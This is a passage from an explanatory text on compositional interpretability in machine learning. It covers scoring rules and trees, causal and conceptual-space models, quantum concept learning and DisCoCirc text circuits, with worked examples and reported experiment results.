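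| At most 100 days? | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| At least 11 degrees? | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 |

If the leaf for later, warmer days holds 5,200 rentals (an invented figure), the sum is 0 + 0 + 5,200 + 0 = 5,200. In any tree, the sum likewise equals the value of a single leaf. A single 1 enters at the bottom. A question box that receives a 1 passes it to exactly one of its outputs, and a box that receives a 0 passes on only 0s, so exactly one leaf receives a 1.

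The flag also has a plain meaning: it shows whether this case has reached this point in the tree. The drawing doesn't make clear which inputs each condition uses. The temperature box also receives the date, and only its label indicates that the date isn't used. Tull and colleagues give an alternative drawing in which each condition receives only the inputs it needs.

### What the definition recovers, and the missing limit on size

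In all these models, the boxes of the diagram are the parts people already read. The rows of the scoring table are rule boxes, and the branches of the tree are wires. This is the definition's main success with the standard examples, because it explains their readability without a special clause for each type of model. The diagrams also show what a model leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges don't know this. In the scoring system's diagram, a judge can see that no wire carries that information.

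However, the definition sets no limit on size. A tree with 10,000 leaves has 9,999 question boxes, and if each one holds a question such as "at least 11 degrees?", the interpretation is as complete as that of the tree with four leaves. A linear model with 10,000 labelled weights also passes. Practitioners usually require such models to be sparse, with few rules or few nonzero weights, but the definition does not.

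The definition captures what Lipton calls decomposability but misses what he calls simulatability. The large tree is decomposable because each of its questions makes sense on its own. It is not simulatable because nobody could work through 9,999 questions in a reasonable time. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable as a class, and that a big enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A person could do the compact network's arithmetic by hand without knowing what any of it represented.

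Simulatability has two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. Size can grow much faster than that work. If the large tree is evenly balanced, no case needs more than 14 questions, so a person can check any single prediction in a minute or two. In the large linear model, however, every prediction may use all 10,000 weights. The string diagram doesn't show the tree's advantage, because all 9,999 boxes run on every input.

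Rudin describes a lending model with a similar property. It refuses a loan if any one of several combinations of conditions holds, for example "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". Even if the model contained hundreds of combinations, the bank could fully justify a refusal by citing one that applied. To explain an approval, the bank would have to show that none of the combinations applied.

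Researchers who want small models therefore make size part of the training goal. The algorithm behind the decision list looks for the list that minimises

(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Later work on compositional interpretability adds a comparable penalty based on description length. Finding the best small model is a hard search problem, although Rudin reports that the algorithm solved the rearrest case in under a minute. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that methods that optimise for sparsity take significantly longer to train.

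Models with more inputs are more prone to data-entry errors, as well as harder to read. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, independently of one another, about 73% of surveys with 130 factors contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS surveys have sometimes decided bail outcomes.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

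Readability would matter little for high-stakes decisions if readable models made far more mistakes than opaque ones. Rudin claims that simple models often perform about as well as opaque ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of ages, debts and prior arrests, once the data is properly prepared. She and her co-authors repeated the point in their 2021 survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

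Rudin's best-known evidence is that the three-rule list and COMPAS have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This is weak evidence about opaque models, because Rudin describes COMPAS as a secret formula that people could probably read. Two other cases are more relevant. In a 2018 contest on credit data from the scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for a black box plus an explanation, but interpretable models did just as well and one of them won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading the models, finding faults in the data and correcting them.

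Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, together called the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model. The argument depends on the set being large, and its size varies between datasets.

Linear models and decision trees come close to opaque models on some datasets and fall well short on others. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression (a linear model for classification) and decision trees with XGBoost, which combines many trees into one opaque model. It scores them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts every class equally. Logistic regression comes close to XGBoost on one dataset, with 0.701 against 0.716, but scores far lower on another, with 0.358 against 0.974. A decision tree reaches 0.932 on that second dataset. When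 the better of the two readable models is chosen for each dataset, the gap is below 0.05 on five of the seven datasets and is 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The comparison does not report the size of the trees, so some may be too large to read.

The broadest test is the public leaderboard *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which uses 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053 and rates models by how often they beat each other. A default random forest, another combination of trees, scores 1,000, and a model that leads another by 400 points is expected to beat it 91% of the time. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard with 99 entries. The table below also shows each model's improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method on a dataset reduces the model's error, averaged over datasets.

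| Model | Classification rating | Improvability | Regression rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (opaque) | 1,920 | 5.7% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| XGBoost (opaque) | 1,365 | 20.1% | 1,444 | 11.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |

Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained on many tables that predicts on a new one without further training. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model whose diagram resembles that of a linear model, but with a learned curve in place of each weight. Some versions also add terms for pairs of inputs.

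Linear models do badly here, especially in regression, where the task is to predict a number. The results for explainable boosting machines are more favourable to Rudin. In classification, they have nearly caught up with XGBoost, the kind of opaque model Rudin had in mind in 2018. XGBoost's 63-point lead implies that it wins only about 59% of the time. Both now trail the foundation models by a wide margin. Improvability measures relative error, though, so a 22% reduction might mean an error of 0.078 instead of 0.100, and whether that justifies an opaque model depends on the decision the model is used for.

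The leaderboard leaves much of Rudin's claim untested. It omits short decision lists, small trees and point-scoring systems. Its datasets are fixed, so it can't measure gains from the kind of data repair that helped in New York. But it also makes the readable models look better than they should, because its entries for XGBoost, boosting machines and linear models each combine several fitted versions, all of which a judge would have to read. Billa and colleagues included small trees among the 16 interpretable methods they ran on 216 datasets. They found a clear ranking in regression, led by explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula), but no stable ranking in classification. However, they compared interpretable methods only with each other.

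Part of an opaque model can be made readable with very little loss of accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last step of a foundation model with a weighted average over training examples, so a user can see how much each example contributed to a prediction. Across 55 datasets, the three versions of this model average between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy, against 82.91% for a comparable model with an ordinary neural network as its last step. In Tull and colleagues' terms, this gives the top box a label. The interpretation is partial because the network below that box still turns each case into 512 unlabelled numbers.

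The gap therefore has to be measured for each task. Rudin has proposed requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model for high-stakes decisions to also report how accurate interpretable methods are.

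## Testing causal models and conceptual spaces

After linear and rule-based models, Tull and colleagues apply their definition to two kinds of model with richer structure. Causal models describe what causes what, so people can use them to predict the effect of changing something. Conceptual space models, which come from cognitive science, treat concepts such as "yellow" and "sweet" as regions of a space.

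### From a causal graph to a string diagram

Researchers usually draw a causal model as a graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. Tull and colleagues' example has four variables: a person's age (A), background conditions such as education and socio-economic status (B), whether the person smokes (S), and whether they develop lung cancer (L). Age affects background, background affects smoking, and all three affect the risk of lung cancer.

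Each variable has a mechanism, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. Multiplying the four mechanisms gives the probability of any combination of A, B, S and L. Background is hidden in this model, meaning that it isn't one of the outputs, so the model sums over it:

P(S, L, A) = Σ_B P(L | S, B, A) · P(S | B) · P(B | A) · P(A)

The graph becomes a string diagram with one box for each mechanism. Each box has an input wire for each direct cause and one output wire for the variable itself. The output wire is copied to every box that takes the variable as an input, and once more if the variable is an output of the model.

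```
  A      L          S
  |      |          |
  |  +-------+      |
  |  |  c_L  |      |
  |  +-------+      |
  |    | | |        |
  |    | | +----o---+    copy S
  |    | |      |
  |    | |   +-----+
  |    | |   | c_S |
  |    | |   +-----+
  |    | |      |
  |    | +--o---+        copy B
  |    |    |
  |    | +-----+
  |    | | c_B |
  |    | +-----+
  |    |    |
  +----o----+            copy A
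       |
    +-----+
    | c_A |
    +-----+
```

In a string diagram, the points of the causal graph become wires, and the mechanisms, which the graph leaves out, become boxes. String diagrams are also more general than these graphs. For example, *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability* (2022) uses them for causal structures with open input wires.

Every wire and box in the smoking diagram has a label, so the interpretation is complete at the level of labels. Tull and colleagues note that the concrete interpretation still has a gap at B, because "background conditions" doesn't specify a definite set of values. Some other causal models can't even be fully labelled, because they include a hidden variable only to allow for an unknown common cause that researchers can't rule out.

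### Observing smoking and forcing it

Some invented numbers show what the boxes are for. Half the population is under 21. Of these, 40% come from a disadvantaged background, compared with 60% of everyone else. Among disadvantaged people 80% smoke, and among advantaged people 20% do. The cancer risks are far too high to be realistic, but they keep the arithmetic simple:

| Age and background | Share of everyone | Share of smokers | Share of non-smokers | Risk if smoking | Risk if not |
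|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 21, advantaged | 30% | 12% | 48% | 11% | 1% |
| Under 21, disadvantaged | 20% | 32% | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| 21 or over, advantaged | 20% | 8% | 32% | 16% | 6% |
| 21 or over, disadvantaged | 30% | 48% | 12% | 20% | 10% |

In every row, smoking adds 10 percentage points to the risk.

Conditioning on smoking means looking only at people who smoke. Their average risk is 0.12 × 11 + 0.32 × 15 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.48 × 20 = 17%. The same calculation for non-smokers gives 4%, so the gap is 13 percentage points.

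A do-intervention, written do(S = s), forces the variable to take a value whatever its causes. In the diagram, the analyst cuts out the box c_S, discards the copy of B that fed it, and puts a fixed state s on the wire S. B now runs only to the cancer box:

P(L; do(S = s)) = Σ_A,B P(L | s, B, A) · P(B | A) · P(A)

This formula weights each row by its share of the whole population. If everyone had to smoke, the risk would be 0.30 × 11 + 0.20 × 15 + 0.20 × 16 + 0.30 × 20 = 15.5%. If nobody could smoke, it would be 5.5%. The gap is now 10 points, the amount smoking adds in each row.

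The other 3 points come from who smokes. Smokers are more likely to be disadvantaged and to be 21 or over, and both raise the risk, but forcing someone to smoke doesn't make either more likely. 56% of smokers are 21 or over, but if everyone had to smoke, the figure would be 50%, the same as in the whole population.

Researchers who never recorded background could not recover the right answer from these data. If they compared smokers with non-smokers of the same age and averaged over the two age groups, they would get a gap of 12.3 points. Much research on causal models is about when incomplete data are enough to determine the effect of an intervention.

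An intervention can also replace a mechanism with a new mechanism instead of a fixed value. Tull and colleagues describe a health policy that gives everyone under 21 a 90% probability of not smoking and doesn't affect older people. The new smoking box needs an extra input wire from A, because smoking now depends directly on age. In the invented population, the policy cuts smoking among under-21s from 44% to 10% and the overall cancer risk from 10.5% to 8.8%. Any replacement is allowed if it doesn't create a loop. Diagram surgery extends this idea to string diagrams that aren't causal.

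The probabilities do not determine which way the arrows point. Suppose an analyst reverses the arrow between age and background, so that half of people are disadvantaged and 60% of those are 21 or over, compared with 40% of the advantaged. The reversed diagram gives every combination of values the same probability as the original, and its boxes have equally readable labels, such as "age given background". But if a government made everyone disadvantaged, the share of people aged 21 or over would stay at 50% according to the original diagram and rise to 60% according to the reversed one. A complete interpretation doesn't rule out the reversed diagram. People reject it because they already know that being disadvantaged doesn't make anyone older.

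### Functional causal models

A functional causal model splits each mechanism into a deterministic function and a noise variable, which stands for everything the model leaves out. For example, whether someone wakes with a headache might be written as H = f(A, U), where A now means taking an aspirin and U is noise with its own probability distribution. Researchers can put any model that uses probability tables into this form, usually in several ways.

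The extra detail lets an analyst ask what would have happened in a particular case. Tull and colleagues use the example of Mary, who took no aspirin and woke with a headache. To find out whether an aspirin would have prevented it, an analyst uses these two facts to narrow down the value of the noise U, then changes A to "aspirin" and runs the function again with the same noise.

Probability tables can't answer this question. Suppose half of people wake with a headache whether or not they take an aspirin, and U is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Aspirin might do nothing, so that H = U and Mary would still have had her headache. Or it might cure everyone who would have had a headache and give one to everyone else, so that H = U without aspirin and 1 − U with it, and Mary would have been fine. Both functions match the tables exactly.

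Replacing tables with functions introduces noise variables, which usually have no meaning that anyone can state. The interpretation therefore tends to become less complete, but people can answer more questions with the new model.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

A neural network is also a causal model of its own computation. Its inputs act as the noise variables, and setting a neuron to a fixed value is an intervention. Many XAI methods, including feature attribution, study causes in this sense.

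Tull and colleagues call such questions M-type, because they concern only the model, and contrast them with W-type questions about the world it describes. In the invented population, a network whose only input is whether a person smokes could learn to predict the correct risks, 17% for smokers and 4% for non-smokers. Switching its input from "non-smoker" to "smoker" raises its output by 13 percentage points. That is a true causal statement about the network, but making a person smoke raises their risk by 10 percentage points.

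Giving the network more inputs doesn't remove the problem. If age and background are also inputs, switching the smoking input correctly adds 10 points. Switching only the age input adds 5, but the real effect of being older in this population is 7 points, because age also changes background, which in turn changes smoking.

Tull and colleagues give a medical example. A model predicts a person's risk of a stroke within five years from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. For one person, it correctly predicts a risk of 15%, and LIME assigns exercise an importance of +0.2 and body mass index −0.1. These scores correctly describe the model, but it would be foolish for the person to exercise less or gain weight because of them. In reality, changing one of these things may change the others, and the model may have learned a correlation that isn't causal.

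Lending is a harder case because the output of the bank's model actually determines who gets a loan. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that a salary £5,000 higher and two pets would have changed the result. This is true of the decision, but buying two pets would not make the applicant any more likely to repay, because the model's structure does not match the causes of repayment. Earning more may also change other inputs, such as savings, so the applicant may be unable to match the application described in the explanation. For this reason, Tull and colleagues reject the claim, made in much of the literature, that counterfactual explanations are counterfactuals in the causal sense.

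Tull and colleagues list causal models as compositionally interpretable, but by this they mean only models whose arrows match causes in the world, not the causal model that every network contains. The restriction is sensible, but their definition of an interpretation doesn't include it. They suggest that a technique called causal abstraction might make an uninterpretable network behave approximately like an interpretable causal model.

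### Conceptual spaces

Peter Gärdenfors proposed conceptual spaces in 2000 as a geometric account of how people and machines represent concepts. *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) describes these spaces as a middle ground between systems of symbols and neural networks. A space consists of domains such as colour, taste and sound, each with one or more dimensions. Sound, for example, has pitch and volume.

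A concept is a convex region, which means that anything between two examples of the concept is also an example. If two shades are yellow, so is every shade on the straight line between them. Gärdenfors supports this with experiments on how people divide colours, and argues that convex regions are easier to learn.

In a string diagram, each domain is a wire. An instance, such as a particular banana, is a state on each wire. A concept is an effect, so placing it on top of the instance leaves no open wires. The diagram is then a number that measures how well the instance fits the concept. Domains that aren't part of the concept are discarded.

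### Yellow, sweet food

*Interacting Conceptual Spaces* (2016) builds a space for food from colour, taste and texture. Colour consists of hue from 0 to 360 degrees, plus saturation and brightness from 0 to 1. Taste has five dimensions from 0 to 1 (sweet, sour, bitter, salt and savoury), and texture runs from 0 for liquid to 1 for solid. A colour is yellow if its hue is between 45 and 75 and its saturation is at least 0.5. A taste is sweet if its sweetness is at least 0.5 and no other taste is above 0.5. The concept "yellow and sweet" discards texture:

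```
 +--------+  +-------+  discard
 | yellow |  | sweet |     |
 +--------+  +-------+     |
     |           |         |
   colour      taste    texture
     |           |         |
   +---+       +---+     +---+
   | c |       | t |     | x |
   +---+       +---+     +---+
```

The number for the whole diagram is the product of the numbers for each wire. Here are three foods with invented measurements, where the tastes not shown are all below 0.5:

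| Food | Hue | Saturation | Sweetness | Sourness | Yellow | Sweet | Yellow and sweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe banana | 55 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lemon | 58 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green apple | 100 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A graded concept replaces the sharp boundary with a score between 0 and 1. One common choice is a bell curve, exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²), where μ is the best example and σ sets how quickly the score falls. Suppose yellow is centred on a hue of 60 with σ = 15, and sweet on a sweetness of 0.8 with σ = 0.2. A fruit with hue 75 and sweetness 0.6 is one σ from the centre on both wires. It scores about 0.61 for each concept and 0.61 × 0.61 ≈ 0.37 for the two together.

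Multiplying the scores treats the domains as independent, which doesn't suit every concept. Bananas may be yellow and sweet, or green and bitter. A concept that accepts any banana colour with any banana taste would also accept a yellow, bitter banana. The convex alternative is the line joining the two examples in the combined space. This line includes half-ripe bananas but excludes yellow, bitter ones.

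Convexity also depends on the layout of the domain. Red lies at both ends of the hue scale, so the midpoint between reds at 10 and 350 degrees is 180, which is cyan. Red is therefore not convex on this scale, although it would be if the scale started elsewhere. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026) points out in a study of chess strategies that choosing suitable dimensions is even harder when they can't be seen or tasted.

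Hand-built conceptual spaces fit the definition well, because every domain and concept has a label and every point on the colour wire represents a particular colour. A space learned from data usually has labelled wires but no agreed meaning for each point. Its concepts supply part of the missing meaning, because people can interpret a point by how well it fits "red" or "blue".

### Learning concepts from pictures

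Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, tested whether a machine could learn a conceptual space. Their software generated pictures of a single shape on a black background, using three shapes (square, triangle, circle), colours (red, green, blue), sizes and vertical positions. Each picture had four labels, such as "blue, small, circle, top". They used 3,000 pictures for training and 300 each for development and testing.

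Their first model, the Conceptual VAE, adapts a standard design, the variational autoencoder. An encoder network compresses each picture into a bell curve over a few numbers, and a decoder network is trained to redraw the picture from a sample drawn from that curve. In the standard design, training also pulls all the curves towards one fixed curve. The Conceptual VAE instead learns a separate curve for each of the 12 labels and places it on the dimension for that label's domain. For a picture of a green, medium triangle at the bottom, training pulls the colour coordinate towards the curve for "green", the size coordinate towards the curve for "medium", and so on. Two spare dimensions capture any remaining variation.

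To classify a new picture, the model picks the label in each domain whose curve is closest to the encoder's. On the development pictures, it was right every time for colour and shape and more than 98% of the time for size and position. Accuracy was similarly high on the test pictures. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary image network would manage this easily, and they used the task to check that the learned concepts were usable.

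The learned dimensions mostly matched the intended domains. "Medium" lay between "small" and "large", and "centre" lay between "top" and "bottom", although the labels didn't specify an order. When the researchers changed one coordinate and kept the rest fixed, the decoder produced pictures that changed in only one respect, including shapes partway between a triangle and a circle. With a second set of pictures in rainbow colours, the colour dimension ran blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow, green. The software that made the pictures puts red at both ends of its hue scale, but the model grouped the reds together and split the hue circle between green and blue, where the training colours had a gap.

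In the run that the researchers plotted, the size dimension also seemed to carry some information about colour, so the label "size" was not quite accurate. High classification scores did not reveal this. It was visible only in a plot of the size coordinate, coloured by the colour of each shape.

The encoder also limits what people can understand. If the model labels a shape "large", people can see that its size coordinate is close to the curve for "large". But they can't see how the encoder, a convolutional network with four layers, turned the pixels into that coordinate, so the encoder is as opaque to them as the box labelled "loan decision".

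### Disentangled representations

The labels specified the Conceptual VAE's domains of colour, size, shape and position, so the model did not find them on its own. Researchers call a learned space disentangled if its dimensions correspond to separate, meaningful factors like these. An earlier model, the β-VAE, is designed to find such factors without labels by giving extra weight to the pull towards the fixed curve. It sometimes finds recognisable ones, such as the width of a chair, but researchers still disagree about how far this can work without supervision.

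Tull and colleagues draw on a more exact definition, which uses symmetries. Each factor has its own set of reversible changes, such as turning the colour wheel or shifting a shape upwards, and the model has a box for each change. Doing one change and then another must equal the box for the combined change. Changes to different factors act on separate wires:

g = g₁ ⊗ g₂ ⊗ … ⊗ gₙ

Changing a shape's colour should therefore leave the size wire unchanged. The Conceptual VAE run with colour information in its size dimension would fail this test if recolouring a shape shifted its size coordinate. The definition makes "separate" precise, but people still have to decide what counts as "meaningful" by recognising the symmetries.

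### The quantum version

The second model of Tull, Shaikh and colleagues replaces the four number lines with four qubits, one for each domain. For each qubit, an image network outputs three rotation angles that determine the qubit's state. Each concept is a measurement with two outcomes, "yes" and "no", and the probability of "yes" measures how well the picture fits the concept. The researchers trained the model on the same 3,000 pictures with their correct labels, plus 3,000 examples with wrong labels. They simulated the qubits on an ordinary computer.

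| Domain | Conceptual VAE, development | Quantum model, development | Quantum model, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size | above 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Position | above 98% | 99% | 96% |

The results are about as good as those of the Conceptual VAE, so they give no reason to prefer qubits for this task. The rainbow colours were harder to fit on a single qubit. Accuracy on colour reached 95% after some adjustments to training. The researchers acknowledge that they hand-picked the neatest of the three arrangements they show.

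The geometry also differs from Gärdenfors'. The definite states of a qubit form a sphere, and a concept can be a point on it. An instance at an angle θ from that point scores cos²(θ/2). Two instances 120 degrees from the concept, on opposite sides of it, both score 1/4, but the point halfway between them on the far side of the sphere scores 0. An instance between two partial matches can therefore fail to match at all, which a convex concept would not allow. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues conclude that quantum models are best seen as distinct from conceptual spaces.

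The researchers hoped that entanglement between qubits would help with concepts that connect domains. To test this, they invented the "twike", which is either a red circle or a blue square. A model that scores colour and shape separately can't learn it, because a model that accepts red, blue, circles and squares also accepts red squares. A model with entangling operations between the colour and shape qubits identified twikes in the test pictures with 100% accuracy. This shows that connecting the domains helps, but it doesn't show a benefit from using quantum physics to connect them. The researchers acknowledge that the twike also has a classical description, and they did not test whether a Conceptual VAE with correlated dimensions could learn it.

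Another experiment shows that a concept's label and accuracy may not reveal what a model has learned. A single qubit learned "red or blue" with 100% accuracy, but the concept it used was in effect one colour somewhere between the two. This works when green is the only alternative. The researchers expect that with more colours, a proper "red or blue" would need a mixture of states.

### Later work

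Independent work on these models has been limited. The closest follow-up is a master's thesis, *Quantum Theory in Knowledge Representation* (Gauderis, 2023), which builds on an earlier, purely quantum report of the experiments, *Formalising and Learning a Quantum Model of Concepts* (2023). Gauderis also trained a model to learn quantum concepts from raw data, then combined the concepts into larger circuits, which solved every puzzle in a set of visual puzzles similar to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test. This is better evidence for composition than classifying single shapes, because solving the puzzles requires combining learned concepts.

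Other researchers have applied Gärdenfors' ideas to networks not designed around concepts. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes that DINO, a vision network trained without labels, represents visual concepts as convex regions around typical examples. *Stories in Space* (2026) applies conceptual spaces to in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from its prompt. It notes that researchers often have no theory of which dimensions to expect and must infer them from behaviour or internal activity. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues avoided that difficulty by choosing the four domains before training.

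## Testing text circuits, with the results of trained examples

Unlike a picture of a shape, a text has a grammar that determines which words act on which, so the wires and boxes of its diagram can come from the text itself. Coecke and his collaborators first used this idea in DisCoCat, which produces one meaning for each sentence, and later in DisCoCirc, which produces a circuit for a whole text.

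### DisCoCat: one meaning for each sentence

DisCoCat (short for "distributional compositional categorical") is the theory of sentence meaning that Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark published in 2010. Each word is a state, and its wires depend on its grammatical type. A noun has one wire, of type n. A transitive verb such as "plays" has an n wire for its subject, another for its object, and an s wire for the resulting sentence. In "Alice plays football", the nouns connect to the verb and only the s wire stays open:

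```
                  s
                  |
    +----n----+   |   +----n-----+
    |         |   |   |          |
+-------+   +-----------+   +----------+
| Alice |   |   plays   |   | football |
+-------+   +-----------+   +----------+
```

In a common implementation, a noun is a list of numbers and a transitive verb is a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor. Joining two wires means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, an operation called contraction. Tull and colleagues write the meaning of the sentence as

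sentence(k) = Σ_i Σ_j Alice(i) · plays(i, k, j) · football(j)

In an invented example, each noun has two numbers, one for how much it is like a person and one for how much it is like a game. Alice is (0.9, 0.1) and football is (0.1, 0.9). The sentence wire also has two numbers, "plausible" and "implausible". The verb's eight entries send a person playing a game to "plausible" and the other three combinations to "implausible". "Alice plays football" scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for plausible, while "football plays Alice" scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A model that just added up the three words would give both sentences the same meaning.

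The tensors soon become large. With 300 numbers on each wire, the tensor for a single transitive verb has 300³ = 27 million entries. In *Mu-DisCoCat*, Abbaszadeh (2026) describes learning these tensors as a scaling bottleneck and uses quantum circuits to avoid it, since the joint state of several qubits is a tensor. Researchers had already run DisCoCat on IBM's quantum hardware when *Foundations for Near-Term Quantum Natural Language Processing* appeared in 2020.

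A DisCoCat diagram also covers only a single sentence. Three sentences about Alice give three separate values on s wires, and no wire for Alice runs from one sentence to the next.

### DisCoCirc: a wire for each person or thing

DisCoCirc (distributional compositional circuits) gives a wire to each person or thing that a text mentions (linguists call these discourse referents). An adjective or intransitive verb is a box on one wire, and a transitive verb is a box on two. An adverb is a box with a hole in it, so "quickly" takes in the box for "walks" and returns a box for "walks quickly". Programmers usually implement such a box as ordinary boxes placed before and after whatever fills the hole.

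Here is the circuit for a three-sentence story: "Bob walks north. Alice walks south. Alice follows Bob." Bob's wire starts in a state labelled "person", which stands for someone about whom the text has said nothing yet. The first sentence puts the box "walks north" on that wire. The second starts a wire for Alice and puts "walks south" on it. The third puts the box "follows" across both wires. To ask whether Alice and Bob are going in the same direction, the analyst places that statement on top as an effect:

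```
  +------------------------+
  |     same direction     |
  +------------------------+
      |                |
  +------------------------+
  |        follows         |
  +------------------------+
      |                |
  +-------+        +-------+
  | walks |        | walks |
  | south |        | north |
  +-------+        +-------+
      |                |
    Alice             Bob
      |                |
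  +--------+       +--------+
  | person |       | person |
  +--------+       +--------+
```

If the story also mentioned Claire, the analyst would discard her wire before asking the question. Swapping the first two sentences leaves the circuit unchanged, because their boxes are on separate wires. Moving "Alice follows Bob" to the start gives a different circuit, in which Alice ends up walking south. Text circuits leave out much of a language's particular grammar and style. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026), which covers text circuits for English and Urdu, reports that researchers have therefore suggested the circuits are to some degree independent of language.

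Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, built a version of this model by hand, with exact answers. North is 0 and south is 1. "Follows" throws away the follower's value and replaces it with a copy of the other person's. In the story above, Alice starts at 1 and Bob at 0, and after "follows" both are at 0. The model then compares the result with two statements, "same direction" and "opposite direction". The first scores 1/2 and the second scores 0, so the answer is "same direction". (The score is 1/2 because the quantum effect for "same direction" divides its weight equally between north-north and south-south.)

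### What the labels cover

Text circuits get their abstract interpretation from the text. Each wire stands for the current state of a person or thing, and each box stands for how a word changes the states of whatever it acts on. Every wire and box has a label, so the interpretation is complete, and Tull and colleagues count DisCoCirc models as compositionally interpretable. The names on the wires only tell the wires apart. The implementation ignores these names, so swapping "Alice" and "Bob" throughout a story doesn't change the calculation.

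The concrete interpretation is usually missing. In a neural implementation, Alice's wire carries a list of numbers, and nobody has said what each list means. In a quantum implementation, the wire carries one or more qubits, and only a few of their states, such as north and south, have a known meaning.

Entangled states are harder still. In an equal combination of north-north and south-south, measuring Alice's direction gives north half the time, and so does measuring Bob's. An equal combination of north-south and south-north gives the same results for each person separately. Someone who reads the wires one at a time therefore can't distinguish a story in which Alice and Bob go the same way from one in which they go opposite ways.

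Ordinary correlations cause this problem too. If a coin flip sends both people north or both south, neither wire alone shows that they are together. A reader can still list the possible cases, each with a probability and a plain meaning for each person, but no such list exists for an entangled state. Tull and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, training extra boxes as probes. A probe would act on a quantum wire and return an ordinary value with a known meaning, such as a colour.

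### Training on small stories and testing on large ones

Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues tested whether boxes learned from small stories would still work in larger ones. They wrote a program to generate stories in which people walk, turn, follow each other or go in the opposite direction from someone else. Each question asks whether two people are going in the same direction, so guessing is right half the time. In the simpler set of stories, people go north or south and can only turn around. In the other, they can go in four directions and also turn left or right.

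Each person had one qubit, and each word was a small quantum circuit with adjustable angles. The box for "follows" had an extra qubit that it discarded, so it could erase the follower's earlier direction. The researchers fixed some relations between words in advance. For example, "goes in the opposite direction of" was always "follows" and then "turns around", and turning right always undid turning left.

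The researchers trained the boxes on an ordinary computer, using stories with two to eight people. They used about 390 stories for two directions and 874 for four. Training large quantum circuits directly often fails because small changes to the angles have almost no effect on the output, a problem known as barren plateaus. Learning the words in small circuits and then combining them avoids this problem.

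For comparison, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and an LSTM, an older type that reads one word at a time. They also put the questions to GPT-4 in April 2024. The larger stories in this table have up to 20 people, and the researchers simulated the quantum circuits:

| Model | Two directions, training stories | Two directions, larger stories | Four directions, training stories | Four directions, larger stories |
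|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text circuits | 100% | 100% | above 80% | above 80% |
| Transformer | 66% | about 50% | 66% | about 50% |
| LSTM | 68% | about 50% | 73% | about 50% |
| GPT-4 | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

The researchers also used the larger stories to choose which trained model to keep, so the results on those stories are slightly inflated. The choice mattered because, when they repeated the two-direction training on five different splits of the data, all five models scored 100% on small stories but one did noticeably worse on large ones.

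Duneau and colleagues then ran 369 two-direction stories on H1-1, Quantinuum's 20-qubit processor, which stores each qubit in a trapped ion. Of these stories, 240 had 9 to 20 people and 129 had 21 to 30. They ran each circuit 50 times. The largest circuit originally needed 108 qubits, but the software reused qubits that had finished their part of the calculation. Accuracy did not drop significantly as the number of people grew. In separate simulations with up to 20 people, noise at H1-1's level did not reduce accuracy, but much stronger noise did on longer stories.

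The hardware result is weaker evidence about the largest stories because there were few for each number of people, which makes the margins of error wide. The researchers could also use only stories that fitted on 20 qubits, and above 20 people, the stories with more people tended to have fewer sentences. This selection seems to have affected the results, since the transformer was right about 61% of the time on the 129 selected stories but only about 52% on the full collection they came from.

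### What the comparison with other models can show

*Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that quantum models have a measurable advantage over current large language models. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, and Duneau and colleagues themselves write that no fair direct comparison was possible.

The text circuits had several advantages over the transformer and the LSTM. Every name in their stories was replaced with "person", so they had only one noun to learn, whereas names made up about 60% of the other two networks' vocabulary. The circuits also came with fixed relations between words and with wiring that showed who did what to whom. The transformer and the LSTM had to learn all this from a few hundred stories. They got about a third of their training stories wrong, so they had not learned the task well even at the original size.

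GPT-4 scored close to 50% on stories of every size, so its score also gives little information about how it handles longer texts. The researchers submitted the stories in batches of 50, and for one group GPT-4 answered "no" every time. Their prompting method may have caused some of the errors.

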